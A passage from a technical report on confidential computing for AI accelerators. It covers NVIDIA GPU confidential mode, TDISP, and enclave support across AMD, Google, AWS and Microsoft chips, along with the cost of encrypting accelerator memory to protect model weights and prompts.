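| NVLink between Hopper GPUs | Yes | No key is involved |
| NVLink between Blackwell GPUs | No, encrypted by the link hardware | The GPUs |
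| PCIe and bounce buffer, towards the processor | No, encrypted with a second AES-GCM key | The GPU's copy engine and the driver |
| Host memory and network card, towards the user | No, encrypted with TLS | The server program and the user's device |

The server program splits the prompt into tokens before the driver encrypts it. The GPU typically sends the result of each decode step back to the processor, so a small encrypted message crosses the bounce buffer for every new token or batch of tokens. The weights move to the GPU only once, when the server starts, and stay in its memory.

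The host handles the prompt at both ends of this path but never has the key to decrypt it. With a single GPU, the prompt is readable only inside the CPU and GPU packages.

### GPU memory is locked but not encrypted

The large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor cores. Yang, Sonji and Jog state in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* that the H100's HBM is not encrypted. NVIDIA's documents describe this memory as protected, which does not appear to mean encrypted, because the white paper describes the data as being decrypted when it enters the protected region and then processed there.

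The release notes also suggest that confidential mode does not encrypt memory inside the GPU package. NVIDIA specifies that this mode encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, whose memory chips are outside the package. The notes have no such statement for the H100 or the B200, the main data-centre GPU of the Blackwell generation. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted in the B200's memory as well, but their study measured speed and did not test any security property, so this is probably loose wording.

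HBM remains unencrypted because, as Yang and colleagues explain, its connections to the GPU are so small and so deeply embedded in the package that an attacker is unlikely to be able to tap them. Ordinary server memory, by contrast, sits in sockets on the motherboard, where an attacker can insert a device between the memory and the processor. Skipping encryption also lets the GPU use its memory at full speed.

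However, this makes the firewall more important, because a host that got around it would find the weights and prompts unencrypted. The GPU's memory must also be erased thoroughly before another customer uses the GPU. SEC2 does this when the driver frees memory, and a reset deletes the session keys and wipes the protected region before the host can see it again.

An attacker with enough time and equipment might open the GPU package and probe the memory inside. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks like this from its threat model. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, such attacks would carry a high risk of destroying the chip.

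### From Hopper to Blackwell and Rubin

Confidential mode on Hopper was originally limited to one GPU per virtual machine. For larger models, NVIDIA added Protected PCIe mode, which assigns all eight GPUs of a server and the four NVLink switches between them to a single virtual machine. This mode still encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance. NVIDIA also extended attestation to the switches.

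Since one virtual machine has all the GPUs and switches, no other customer's software can use the same links. The remaining danger is that someone could physically tap the links or switches and read the intermediate results that the GPUs exchange, which are derived from the prompts and weights. A customer who is mainly worried about the cloud provider's software may accept this risk, but one worried about technicians in the data centre should not.

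NVIDIA supports this mode only on air-cooled eight-GPU servers, and the customer has to take the whole server. The company with the 70-billion-parameter model needs only two 80-gigabyte GPUs but would have to rent eight.

Blackwell's main addition is encrypted NVLink. The links have their own cryptographic hardware, so the GPUs don't depend on the processor to encrypt this traffic. According to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, this hardware runs at close to the speed of the link. Asad and Grunseid measured a moderate loss of bandwidth on B200s.

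Software support for using several encrypted GPUs in one virtual machine arrived later than the chips. In August 2025 the white paper already described a mode with eight encrypted Blackwell GPUs in one virtual machine, but that month's release notes still allowed only one. A forum user later reported eight B200s working with driver version 590, and by June 2026 Asad and Grunseid were running models on eight of them. A customer should therefore check the release notes for the exact driver version rather than rely on the chip's description.

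Blackwell also has more memory, which can make NVLink unnecessary. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for the 140 gigabytes of weights in the example and some working data. The company could then serve its model from a single GPU, so no data would cross a link between GPUs.

Rubin, the third generation with confidential mode, extends the boundary from a server to a rack. According to NVIDIA, the 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 NVIDIA Vera CPUs in the Vera Rubin NVL72 system form a single security domain, together with the connections between them. VentureBeat reports that each GPU has 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, twice as much as in the Blackwell version of the rack. The largest models, which are spread over many GPUs, can run in such a rack without leaving the protected boundary.

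Besides confidential virtual machines, NVIDIA offers Rubin customers what it calls confidential bare metal, in which an AI company directly controls and verifies a dedicated machine while the data centre's owner stays outside the protected boundary. Because NVIDIA also makes the Vera processors, the customer no longer has to trust Intel or AMD, but depends on NVIDIA for both the CPU and the GPU. In its public description, NVIDIA promises to protect the GPUs' memory and registers but does not explain how or say whether the memory is encrypted.

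### What confidential mode disables

NVIDIA advertises that customers can use confidential mode without changing their code. This is largely true for ordinary AI programs, but the mode disables several functions that engineers use to speed up such programs.

Kernel profiling measures how long each kernel takes and which parts of the GPU it uses. It relies on hardware performance counters, which NVIDIA disables because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is computing. Developers can switch the GPU to a mode that keeps the encryption but allows access to the counters. A GPU in this mode fails attestation, so nobody should be able to use it for real data by mistake.

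Event timing lets a program measure how much time passed between two points in the GPU's work. In confidential mode these times are unreliable, and Asad and Grunseid found that they can even be negative. Some AI software times several versions of a kernel and picks the fastest, so with wrong times it may pick a slow one. Asad and Grunseid describe the restriction as a deliberate defence against timing attacks. However, NVIDIA's release notes list event timing among the functions that a future release might support, which suggests that the restriction may be partly a limitation of the current software.

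With NVSwitch multicast, a GPU sends data once and the switch delivers it to several other GPUs. In confidential mode, the multicast functions return an error. Programs that use multicast to combine results from all the GPUs need another method, which usually sends more data over the links.

Confidential mode also rules out NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets a network card read GPU memory directly and send the data to another server without involving the processor. The network card is outside the boundary, so the firewall blocks it. Data for another server has to go back through the bounce buffers to the virtual machine, which encrypts it again for the network. This matters most for models spread over several servers.

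In confidential mode, NVIDIA also does not support dividing one GPU into several isolated parts or using its service that lets several programs share a GPU at the same time. A company with many small models therefore can't give each one a protected fraction of a GPU.

### What outside researchers could and could not see

Most of what is publicly known about how confidential mode works internally comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The researchers modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to record what it did, intercepted calls to the encryption library, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. They tested a single H100 with an AMD processor, so their experiments do not cover encrypted NVLink or Blackwell.

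The researchers identified six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the routes they could inspect, the contents were protected, but some of the accompanying information was not. In the queue for the GSP, for example, the commands are encrypted, but their sequence numbers and the pointers to the next command are readable, so the host can follow the driver's activity. The host can also change the pointers, which the researchers warn might cause the GSP to skip, repeat or reorder commands.

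An observer on the host could also estimate the size of a memory transfer between the driver and the GSP from how long it takes. The researchers recorded 4,394 such transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. They recommend adding random delays or making all transfers take equally long.

A third weakness is that SEC2 cannot encrypt, so the signals it sends when it finishes a task are unprotected. One of its tasks is erasing memory. The host cannot change the erase commands, because the driver signs them, but it could tamper with the signal that reports completion.

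These findings show that the host can learn about the GPU's activity and perhaps interfere with it, but the researchers did not obtain a prompt or any weights. This is a much smaller failure than a break in the encryption. The researchers reported all of the findings to NVIDIA. In their slides, they conclude that confidential mode, which they call GPU-CC, "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

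The parts of the system the researchers could not examine may matter more. NVIDIA has not documented what the 1,042 registers still visible to the host do. Its talks and patents differ on which of the GPU's security processors produces the attestation report, though both processors are inside the boundary. Most importantly, the CUDA software that handles users' data and starts kernels is closed-source. The researchers could see which keys it fetched but not how it used them, so their account of how it protects prompts and weights is partly informed guesswork.

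A customer can audit the source code of their own enclave program and reproduce its build, but cannot do either for the GPU's firmware. Attestation proves that the GPU runs firmware approved by NVIDIA, but the customer has to trust NVIDIA that the firmware is sound.

### Direct access to private memory with TDISP

Bounce buffers are a workaround that adds a copy and software encryption to every transfer across PCIe. Each route also needs its own protection, which led to some of the gaps in NVIDIA's system. The alternative is to let a trusted GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly.

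The standard for this is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which AMD and other companies developed with PCI-SIG, the industry group responsible for PCIe. It combines three protocols. SPDM authenticates the device and exchanges keys, as in NVIDIA's present design. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe traffic in hardware between the processor's PCIe port and the device, so only ciphertext passes through any switch or physical tap in between. TDISP itself governs how a virtual machine admits the device. It first locks the device's configuration so that the hypervisor cannot change it while the virtual machine inspects it.

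The processor has to support this too. AMD's version is called SEV-TIO (Trusted I/O). The virtual machine examines the device's certificates, its attestation report and a description of how its registers appear in memory. If it accepts the device, the AMD security processor records which virtual machine the device belongs to in a protected table that the hypervisor cannot write to. From then on, the hardware unit that checks devices' memory accesses applies the same ownership rules to the GPU as to the virtual machine.

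In Intel's version, TDX Connect, the TDX Module controls which private memory the device can access. A bit marks trusted traffic on the encrypted PCIe connection. The virtual machine must include the device in its trusted computing base.

TDISP would also help bind a GPU to a particular virtual machine. Only the processor's port and the authenticated device hold the keys to the encrypted connection, so a different GPU could not take the device's place. However, the virtual machine has to trust the device more. With bounce buffers, a compromised GPU can read only what the driver sends it, whereas one with direct access might read other private data, depending on how much memory the virtual machine opens to it.

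Customers cannot yet rely on TDISP for NVIDIA GPUs. AMD published its design in 2023, and NVIDIA built support into Blackwell. But the processor, GPU, firmware and driver must all support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between the chips must pass the encrypted traffic through. The release notes for driver 590 still listed only bounce buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for PCIe encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, and the remaining parts are planned for later versions. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid's B200s were still using bounce buffers with a newer driver and an Intel processor.

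## Which AI chips have an enclave

Large models also run on accelerators other than NVIDIA's GPUs. Anthropic trains and deploys its models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs, and AWS's Trainium and Inferentia chips. In October 2025 OpenAI announced deals with AMD and Broadcom for chips to supplement its NVIDIA GPUs. The blogger elsiejang1 lists these arrangements in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* and points out that a model's weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them.

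Chip makers use words such as "secure" and "confidential" loosely, so it helps to ask four exact questions about each chip.

- Is its memory closed to the host?
- Is the link to it encrypted?
- Does the chip sign its own attestation?
- Can an outsider check that attestation, or only the cloud provider?

The table applies these questions to accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, AWS and Microsoft. "Yes" means the feature is in products on sale and people outside the company have used it. "Claimed" means the maker states it but has published few details. "No documented support" means the maker's description of the chip contains no such claim, which does not prove that the feature is missing.

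| Chip | Memory closed to the host | Encrypted link | Chip signs its attestation | Outsiders can check it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | Yes | To the processor, but not between GPUs | Yes | Yes | On sale |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Yes | To the processor and between GPUs | Yes | Yes | On sale |
| NVIDIA Rubin | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Known only from NVIDIA's description |
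| AMD Instinct MI300 to MI350 | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | On sale |
| AMD Instinct MI455X (MI400 series) | Claimed | Claimed, optional between GPUs | Claimed | No documented method | Known only from AMD's description |
| Google TPU (Trillium, Ironwood), as rented | No | No documented support | No documented support | No | On sale |
| Google TPU in Private AI Compute | Claimed | Claimed between servers | No, a separate Google chip anchors it | Only auditors whom Google admits | In service since November 2025 |
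| Google TPU 8tx | – | – | – | – | Announced in November 2026, not yet available |
| AWS Trainium | Claimed, through AWS's hypervisor and hardware | Planned in 2024 | No documented support | Only for the rented machine's software | On sale |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | No documented support | No documented support | No documented support | No documented support | In use in Microsoft's data centres |

Only Hopper and Blackwell offer all four today, and traffic on NVLink is readable when a customer uses several Hopper GPUs. Even these GPUs fall short of what RAND recommends for the most dangerous models. As elsiejang1 notes, RAND's fourth security level requires an enclave that resists physical attacks, and RAND found in 2024 that GPU enclaves did not resist them.

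### AMD and Microsoft

AMD may become the first alternative to NVIDIA. In its 2026 white paper on the MI455X, AMD says the GPU supports a TEE with Trusted I/O, AMD's scheme for admitting devices to a confidential virtual machine. The chip has a hardware root of trust and supports SPDM, which NVIDIA's GPUs also use to authenticate themselves. Up to 72 of these GPUs work together in a rack, and a cryptographic unit in each link can encrypt traffic between them with AES-256-GCM. AMD says a virtual machine spread over several GPUs does not need to trust the host's operating system.

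The white paper does not explain how a customer obtains the GPU's attestation report or which approved values to compare it with, whereas NVIDIA runs a public service for this. It also does not describe how AMD protects the main connection to the processor, which on the MI455X is AMD's Infinity Fabric. This connection gives the processor direct access to GPU memory, and an enclave has to restrict that access to the right virtual machine. AMD may well have solved both problems, but a key service cannot release a key to this GPU without a documented report to check.

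The earlier Instinct GPUs appear to have no enclave. In an early-2026 survey of public documentation, elsiejang1 reports that Instinct GPUs have none of their own, but that customers can combine them with Trusted I/O. The second claim is doubtful, because Trusted I/O works only with devices that support it, and elsiejang1 names no Instinct model that does. AMD's wording also suggests that the MI455X is the first Instinct GPU with an enclave. AMD compares the chip's speed and memory with those of its earlier GPUs, but writes that it supports a TEE "like AMD CPUs and NICs" (network cards).

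Microsoft was early to offer NVIDIA's confidential GPUs in its cloud, but it does not claim that its own chip supports confidential computing. *Maia 200*, the launch announcement for Microsoft's inference accelerator, mentions security only as a function of the Azure control plane, the software Microsoft uses to manage its data centres. That software is Microsoft's own, so it does not protect customers from Microsoft.

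### Why secure boot is not enough

Several accelerators have a root of trust and secure boot, which are easy to mistake for an enclave. Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, has both, along with protected test and debugging functions. Two blog posts suggested that it supported confidential computing, but a Google representative said at a Confidential Computing Consortium workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet support it.

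Memory encryption is not the right criterion for whether an AI chip has an enclave, since the H100's memory is probably unencrypted and protected by a firewall instead. An accelerator with only secure boot has no such firewall and cannot prove its state to a remote customer. The survey by elsiejang1 counts the absence of hardware memory encryption from Ironwood's public documentation against the chip.

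Suppose the company with the 70-billion-parameter model moves it to such an accelerator. The attacker has root on the host but has not changed the chip's firmware, so the signature check passes and the chip starts. The approved firmware does not block the host, so the attacker can copy the weights in transit or from the chip's memory, as with any unprotected accelerator. Protected debugging functions do not prevent either kind of copying.

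The company also receives no evidence, because secure boot runs its check inside the machine and the chip sends no signed statement to the key service. A maker could use the same root of trust to sign attestation reports, but it would also have to publish the certificates and approved measurements that outsiders need to verify the reports.

elsiejang1 reports that Google DeepMind listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" under the highest security level of its safety framework in May 2024. Vahdat (2026) announced two additions to Google's eighth TPU generation on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8tx as optimised for "secure and confidential inference", names regulated companies and governments as its intended customers, and lists it as "coming soon".

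The TPU 8t and 8i, which Google presented in April 2026, use Google's own Arm processors as hosts, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that the 8tx uses AMD EPYC processors instead. Google probably made the change because AMD's processors support confidential virtual machines. The change doesn't show whether the TPU itself will block the host and sign its own reports, because Google might instead protect the chip from outside, as it already does in one of its own services.

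### Google's Private AI Compute

In November 2025, Google launched Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models in the cloud for features on users' devices. The data it handles can include messages, audio and screen contents. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promises users that this data is available to no one else, "including Google".

A request first passes through a relay run by an outside company, Cloudflare or Fastly. The relay hides the user's internet address from Google. A frontend server then receives the request and forwards it to an orchestration server, which chooses a TPU machine to run the model. Another server checks the answer against Google's policies before it goes back to the user. All these servers except the TPU machine run in enclaves on ordinary processors, using AMD's SEV-SNP. They encrypt their traffic to each other and refuse connections from any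 server that has not passed attestation.

Google calls its TPU machine a "hardened TPU platform" and claims privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". The machine runs only attested software, and the attestation relies on keys in Titan, Google's separate security chip. Nobody can open a command line on the machine, even in an emergency, and the system discards a user's data when the session ends. For the service as a whole, Google also lists memory encryption and hardware limits on which memory a device may access, but it does not specify whether the encryption covers the TPU's own memory.

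Google's hardened platform tries to make the host trustworthy by removing the ways into it, whereas an enclave is designed to protect data even from a hostile host. The two may protect about equally well against a curious administrator. But if someone finds a flaw in the host's software, only the enclave would still have hardware protecting the data.

Google hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to review Private AI Compute, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work. According to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), which summarises the review, a user's device does not check the servers' attestation reports itself. It uses a fixed public key to encrypt its data so that only the matching private key can decrypt it. Google's internal key store holds the private key and uses it for a frontend server only if that server presents a token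 from Borg Prime, the system that controls all tasks in Google's data centres. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation report. The servers behind the frontend also use Borg Prime's tokens to identify themselves to each other. Private AI Compute therefore uses attestation, but Google verifies the reports and the user's device relies on the result.

The consultants rated three of their eleven findings as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium findings would let an attacker overload the software that sets up the encrypted connections. The third affects privacy, because someone inside Google might compare times to match an anonymous request to the user who had just authenticated. This would be easiest when few people are using the service, or when one user regularly uploads unusually large documents. Google replied that the number of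 simultaneous users makes such matching difficult. The consultants also noted that encryption does not hide the length of a prompt or an answer.

The consultants considered the TPU platform, the most unusual part of the system, when they reviewed the overall architecture, but none of their detailed reviews covered its hardware. They did not review AMD's enclave platform. Google told them that only three programs handle raw user data, but they could not confirm that no other program receives any. The consultants had no direct access to Google's internal tools, so Google staff shared their screen and caused crashes to show that a crash in one of the three programs leaves no copy of its memory behind.

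Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against malicious insiders, and that user data could leak to outsiders only if Google as an organisation decided to allow it. They describe how Borg Prime could then issue a false token to an altered frontend server that sends a copy of each request elsewhere. Only the relay would still offer some protection, by making it hard to pick out a particular person's requests.

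Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable, because whoever designs and builds a chip could add a hidden way to extract data from it. That is true of NVIDIA too. The method of verification still matters, because a false token requires no change to any chip and leaves no evidence that an outsider could find. If users' devices checked signed reports against a public log, Google would have to record the malicious program in the log or forge a report. When a customer rents an NVIDIA GPU from Microsoft, two companies would also have to fail or collude, whereas Google both makes the TPU and operates the data centre.

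At launch, outsiders could verify little. Google publishes a hash of each server program in a public ledger before the program handles any requests, and Pixel users can see in a network log when their phone uses the service. Outsiders cannot tell from a hash alone what the program does or whether the servers are running it. Anderson and colleagues found that only Google and auditors it gives internal access could verify the system's components, and were unsure whether the ledger covers all the configuration files that affect security.

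Google has promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, to open more of its code and binaries to inspection, and to extend its vulnerability rewards to this service. Access to the attestation evidence matters most, because it would connect the hashes in the ledger to the machines that process the data.

### AWS's case for protection outside the chip

AWS also protects its accelerators with measures outside the chip, but it lets customers run their own software there and check what has started. AWS says its operators have no access to a customer's instance (a rented virtual machine) or to the data that the customer sends to an accelerator or GPU. A post on the AWS security blog explicitly extends this claim to Trainium and Inferentia instances.

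AWS made attestation generally available for instances with AI chips and GPUs on 23 September 2025, in all its commercial regions (AWS 2025). The customer prepares a machine image, which contains all the software the instance starts with, and computes its measurement. NitroTPM, the TPM AWS provides to each instance, then reports the measurement of the software that actually started, and AWS's key service can be set to allow decryption only if the two measurements match. Before this, customers could lock their own administrators out of an instance but could not verify that a particular instance was set up this way.

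If the company with the 70-billion-parameter model moves to Trainium, it can therefore ensure that only its approved server program receives the weights. It can also build an image that gives its own staff no access, which AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends for highly sensitive data. Together, these measures provide much of the protection of a confidential virtual machine.

The company gets no evidence from the accelerator itself. NitroTPM reports on the software in the instance, so the company has to trust AWS's assurance that the Trainium chip is genuine and correctly configured. It also relies on AWS's hypervisor and the surrounding hardware to separate the host from the chip's memory, and an attacker who found a serious flaw in that hypervisor might be able to reach the weights. NVIDIA designed the H100's firewall for this situation, but elsiejang1 found no public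 documentation of comparable hardware protection for memory on Trainium or Inferentia.

AWS encrypts the processor's main memory in its recent servers, but this encryption does not cover the accelerator's memory. AWS specifies a separate key for each instance only where the customer has enabled AMD's SEV-SNP.

AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS planned to extend Nitro's encryption to accelerators and GPUs, and that the second generation of Trainium would support the same "end-to-end encrypted flow" as NVIDIA's Blackwell. Amazon also described the plan, adding that Nitro Enclaves had previously operated only on the processor. However, the milestones listed in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) include instance attestation but no encrypted flow to accelerators. Attestation may have replaced the encrypted flow, since *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a company talk, presents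 attestation as a way to bring enclave-like features to instances with GPUs and AI accelerators.

Wilson, an engineer and vice president at Amazon, argues that several layers keep the company's staff out. Storage and networking run on Nitro cards that are physically separate from the host processor. The hypervisor has no command line, remote login or debugging interface that an employee could misuse. AWS authenticates and logs every administrative command, and its service terms make the access restriction contractual. NCC Group reviewed this architecture in 2023 and, according to Wilson, affirmed all the security claims.

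The Nitro Isolation Engine, which became generally available in 2026, addresses much of the concern about hypervisor flaws, because a bug outside this small verified component should not expose a customer's data. AWS's machine-checked proof is 330,000 lines long. It establishes isolation, and also that each verified command does exactly what its specification requires and that errors such as buffer overflows cannot occur. Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Among the accelerators with enclaves described so far, no maker has offered as much for its firmware.

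Still, the proof does not make Trainium an enclave. The engine requires a Graviton5 processor, so Trainium customers benefit from it only if their instance has one. The proof is also about AWS's code, and a remote customer would still need attestation to verify that the machine runs that code.

AWS's protection works well against a rogue employee or another tenant, and probably against a thief who steals an administrator's login. It is a poor choice for customers who must assume that AWS itself is compromised, or that a government could compel it to change its software, because AWS writes the hypervisor, operates the machines, designs Trainium and vouches for the attestation. Wilson is right that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust", but a chip-level enclave from another manufacturer lets the customer place some of that trust in a company other than the one running the machine.

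### What a customer can rent

To get an enclave on the accelerator itself, a customer has to rent an NVIDIA GPU with confidential mode in a confidential virtual machine. Cloud providers support that combination only on some machine types, so the choice is much narrower than the range of GPUs on the market. The table lists offers on Azure and Google Cloud, with AWS's accelerators for comparison.

| Cloud and machine type | Accelerator | Protection on the processor | Where | Release status |
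|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure NCC H100 v5 | NVIDIA H100 NVL | Confidential virtual machine on AMD EPYC | East US 2 and West Europe at launch | Generally available |
| Google Cloud A3 High | One NVIDIA H100 | Intel TDX | One zone each in Iowa, Ohio and the Netherlands | Generally available |
| Google Cloud G4 | NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | AMD SEV | Every region with ordinary G4 machines | Preview since June 2026 |
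| AWS accelerator instances | Trainium or Inferentia | Nitro System with instance attestation | Attestation in all commercial regions | Generally available, without a chip-level enclave |

Azure was the first cloud to offer H100s with confidential computing, according to NVIDIA's announcement (Su, *Now in General Availability*). Microsoft recommended these machines for small and medium-sized models, such as the speech recogniser Whisper and the language model Llama 2. D365Hub's *General Availability*, a copy of Microsoft's announcement, lists the two launch regions. Azure may have added regions since, so its current list is worth checking.

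Google's first confidential GPU machine has a single H100 and is available in three zones, listed in Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*. According to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, customers cannot reserve these machines in advance or combine them into clusters for one large job. Google also cannot move a running machine to other hardware during maintenance, so a production service has to tolerate interruptions. The H100 has also been generally available in Confidential Space since June 2026.

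The company with the 70-billion-parameter model would struggle with this machine, because the model needs two H100s and the company cannot join two machines together. It could store each weight in one byte instead of two, which would shrink the model to 70 gigabytes but leave only 10 of the GPU's 80 gigabytes for all its users' working data. Otherwise it needs a provider that rents out several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, or a GPU with more memory, such as the B200.

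The G4 machines are easier to obtain. Lugani and Narjala write that customers can rent them on demand, reserve them, or use spare capacity that Google may take back. But Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists the G4's processor technology as SEV, while the A3 High uses TDX. If this means AMD's original SEV and not SEV-SNP, the processor lacks the integrity protection that AMD later added against a malicious hypervisor. A customer who wants protection from the cloud provider would need to know which version the G4 uses before choosing it. Google does combine Blackwell GPUs with Intel TDX for Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

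It is less clear whether customers can use the enclave on NVIDIA GPUs in AWS. According to elsiejang1, they can use NVIDIA's confidential mode with the Nitro System. However, that mode needs a confidential virtual machine based on AMD's or Intel's technology, and AWS's announcement of attestation for GPU instances describes only NitroTPM and measured machine images. A customer should ask for an attestation report from the GPU itself before relying on its enclave.

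## Why most specialised AI chips lack one

NVIDIA shipped the first GPU with an enclave in 2023. Google, AWS and Microsoft have all introduced AI chips since then, but none that customers can use yet has an enclave they can verify. The evidence suggests that the main reason was weak demand, more than the difficulty or cost of building an enclave into a specialised chip, and that the long-term work of supporting attestation also discouraged the makers.

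### Chips that their owners use themselves

An enclave protects a customer from whoever operates the machine. NVIDIA sells many of its GPUs to cloud companies that rent them out, so the operator and the user are often different companies. Google designs the TPU, runs it in its own data centres and uses it for its own products. When the operator is also the user, an enclave protects the company only from intruders and its own staff.

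Two remarks from the Confidential Computing Consortium's October 2025 workshop fit this explanation. According to elsiejang1, NVIDIA began researching GPU enclaves six years earlier because one customer asked for it. The Google representative who said that TPUs had no such support added that more demand might put it on the roadmap. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) name scalability, reliability and efficiency, but not security, as the three pillars of Google's TPU design. This is weak evidence because such lists are partly marketing.

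Google also did not have to change the TPU to serve customers who insisted on an enclave. It supplies NVIDIA GPUs instead of TPUs for Private Cloud Compute, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

However, Google no longer builds its AI hardware mainly for itself. According to Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), its cloud business should receive just over half of the company's 2026 investment in machine-learning hardware. Part of that money presumably pays for NVIDIA GPUs and for running Gemini for customers, so the share that serves customers running their own models on TPUs must be smaller. AI companies had also publicly asked for enclaves. As elsiejang1 notes, OpenAI called in May 2024 for protection "beyond the CPU host and into AI accelerators themselves". But chips take years to design, so a request made in 2024 could hardly have influenced those released before 2026.

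### What it costs to encrypt accelerator memory

A processor enclave encrypts everything it writes to main memory. An accelerator reads its memory much faster. To do the same, it would need far more AES engines, which are circuits that only perform AES, the standard cipher.

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a design for a protected AI chip, estimates how much area and power memory encryption would add to Google's first TPU. That chip read its memory at 34 gigabytes per second. A small, low-power AES engine could process 991 megabits per second, or about 790 at the TPU's lower clock speed, so the chip would need 344 engines. They would add 0.3% to its area and 1.8% to its power consumption.

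Memory has become about 200 times faster since then. heise online lists 6,528 gigabytes per second for the TPU 8t and 8,601 for the TPU 8i. The table shows how many engines these chips would need to encrypt all their memory traffic. Graphcore, a British maker of AI chips, built the large engine for a prototype.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Small engines needed (991 megabits per second each) | About 52,700 | About 69,400 |
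| Area of the small engines | 163 mm² | 215 mm² |
| Power of the small engines | 203 watts | 267 watts |
| Large engines needed (16 gigabytes per second each) | 408 | 538 |

For comparison, the entire first TPU measured 331 mm² and used 75 watts. The area and power figures in the table assume 28-nanometre circuits, the same manufacturing generation as that chip. Current processes make circuits much smaller, however, so the engines would probably use a few percent of a modern chip's area and power, which a maker would notice but could accept.

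The extra memory traffic is a bigger problem. Memory encryption typically works as follows:

ciphertext = data XOR AES(key; address, version number)

XOR combines two strings of bits, and XORing the result with either string gives back the other. If the chip used the same address and version number twice with one key, an attacker could XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel out the encryption. The chip must therefore increase the version number each time it writes to a block of memory, and remember the number to decrypt the block later. It also stores an integrity tag for each block to detect tampering. Tags alone do not stop replay attacks, so the chip also needs a tree of hashes over the version numbers, with the root stored inside the chip.

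Intel's SGX stores a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes of data, which adds 11% to memory use and traffic (Hua, Umar and colleagues, *MgX*, 2020). An integrity tag of the same length adds another 11%, and the integrity tree adds more. In the GuardNN simulations, this kind of protection increased memory traffic by 35.3% for inference and 37.8% for training.

Suppose the company with the 70-billion-parameter model runs it on a TPU 8t, which has 216 gigabytes of memory. During decoding, the chip reads all 140 gigabytes of weights for each new token, which takes 21.4 milliseconds. If protection adds 35.3% to the memory traffic, this takes 29.0 milliseconds and the company loses 26% of its throughput, which few operators would accept. The estimate is rough because the simulations used smaller models and a chip like the first TPU.

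### How designers avoid most of this cost

A chipmaker can leave memory inside the chip package unencrypted, as NVIDIA does with the H100's HBM, so that the chip only has to encrypt data leaving the package. PCIe traffic is a tiny fraction of memory traffic. Graphcore's prototype needed only four large engines to encrypt its entire 32-gigabyte-per-second PCIe connection. Google could make the same choice for its TPU 8t and 8i, which also use HBM.

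The disadvantage is weaker protection from someone who can probe the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, describes a general trend in which enclave designers have given up resistance to physical attacks to achieve very low overhead.

The other approach is to encrypt the memory but store much less metadata. A program on an ordinary processor can write to any address at any time, so the processor must store a separate version number for each block. A neural network runs layer by layer in a known order, and the accelerator writes each layer's results in large pieces. MgX can therefore calculate the version numbers instead of storing them.

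The weights do not change during inference, so they can all share one version number. The version number for a layer's results combines the input number and the layer number. For example, when the chip processes layer 12 for input 5,000, it uses the pair (5,000, 12) both to encrypt the results and to decrypt them for the next layer. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the input, the chip can process 2⁵⁶ inputs before it needs a new key.

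The host cannot roll back a version number that never leaves the chip, so the chip does not need the tree of hashes. It still needs integrity tags, but each tag can cover more data. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes adds 12.5% to the traffic, and one for every 512 bytes adds 1.6%.

In simulations, MgX slowed neural networks by less than 1%, compared with 20–30% for general-purpose schemes. GuardNN, which uses the same idea, increased memory traffic by 2.4% during inference. With that much extra traffic, Google's TPU 8t would need 22.0 milliseconds per token instead of 21.4. Hua and colleagues give GuardNN's average inference slowdown as "1.05%", but they probably mean that inference took 1.05 times as long, because elsewhere they report a 5% overhead for one of the networks. They also built a version on an FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable circuits) that encrypts data but doesn't check its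 integrity. It ran at most 3.1% slower, mainly because its three AES engines could not keep up. Lee, Kim and colleagues' 2022 design, TNPU, removed the tree in a similar way.

GuardNN also shows why a specialised chip may be easier to protect than a GPU. The first TPU had only about a dozen instructions. With so few, a designer can make sure that none of them outputs secret data unencrypted. A malicious host can then run the instructions in any order and still get only ciphertext.

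These designs date from 2020 to 2022, and none appears to have become a product. Their tests covered image, speech and recommendation models and the early language model BERT. A modern language-model server stores a growing set of intermediate results for each user and reuses the memory when a conversation ends. Its version numbers would need more bookkeeping, but the method should still work because the server's software tracks when it writes to each part of the memory.

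### Working prototypes from Graphcore and Huawei

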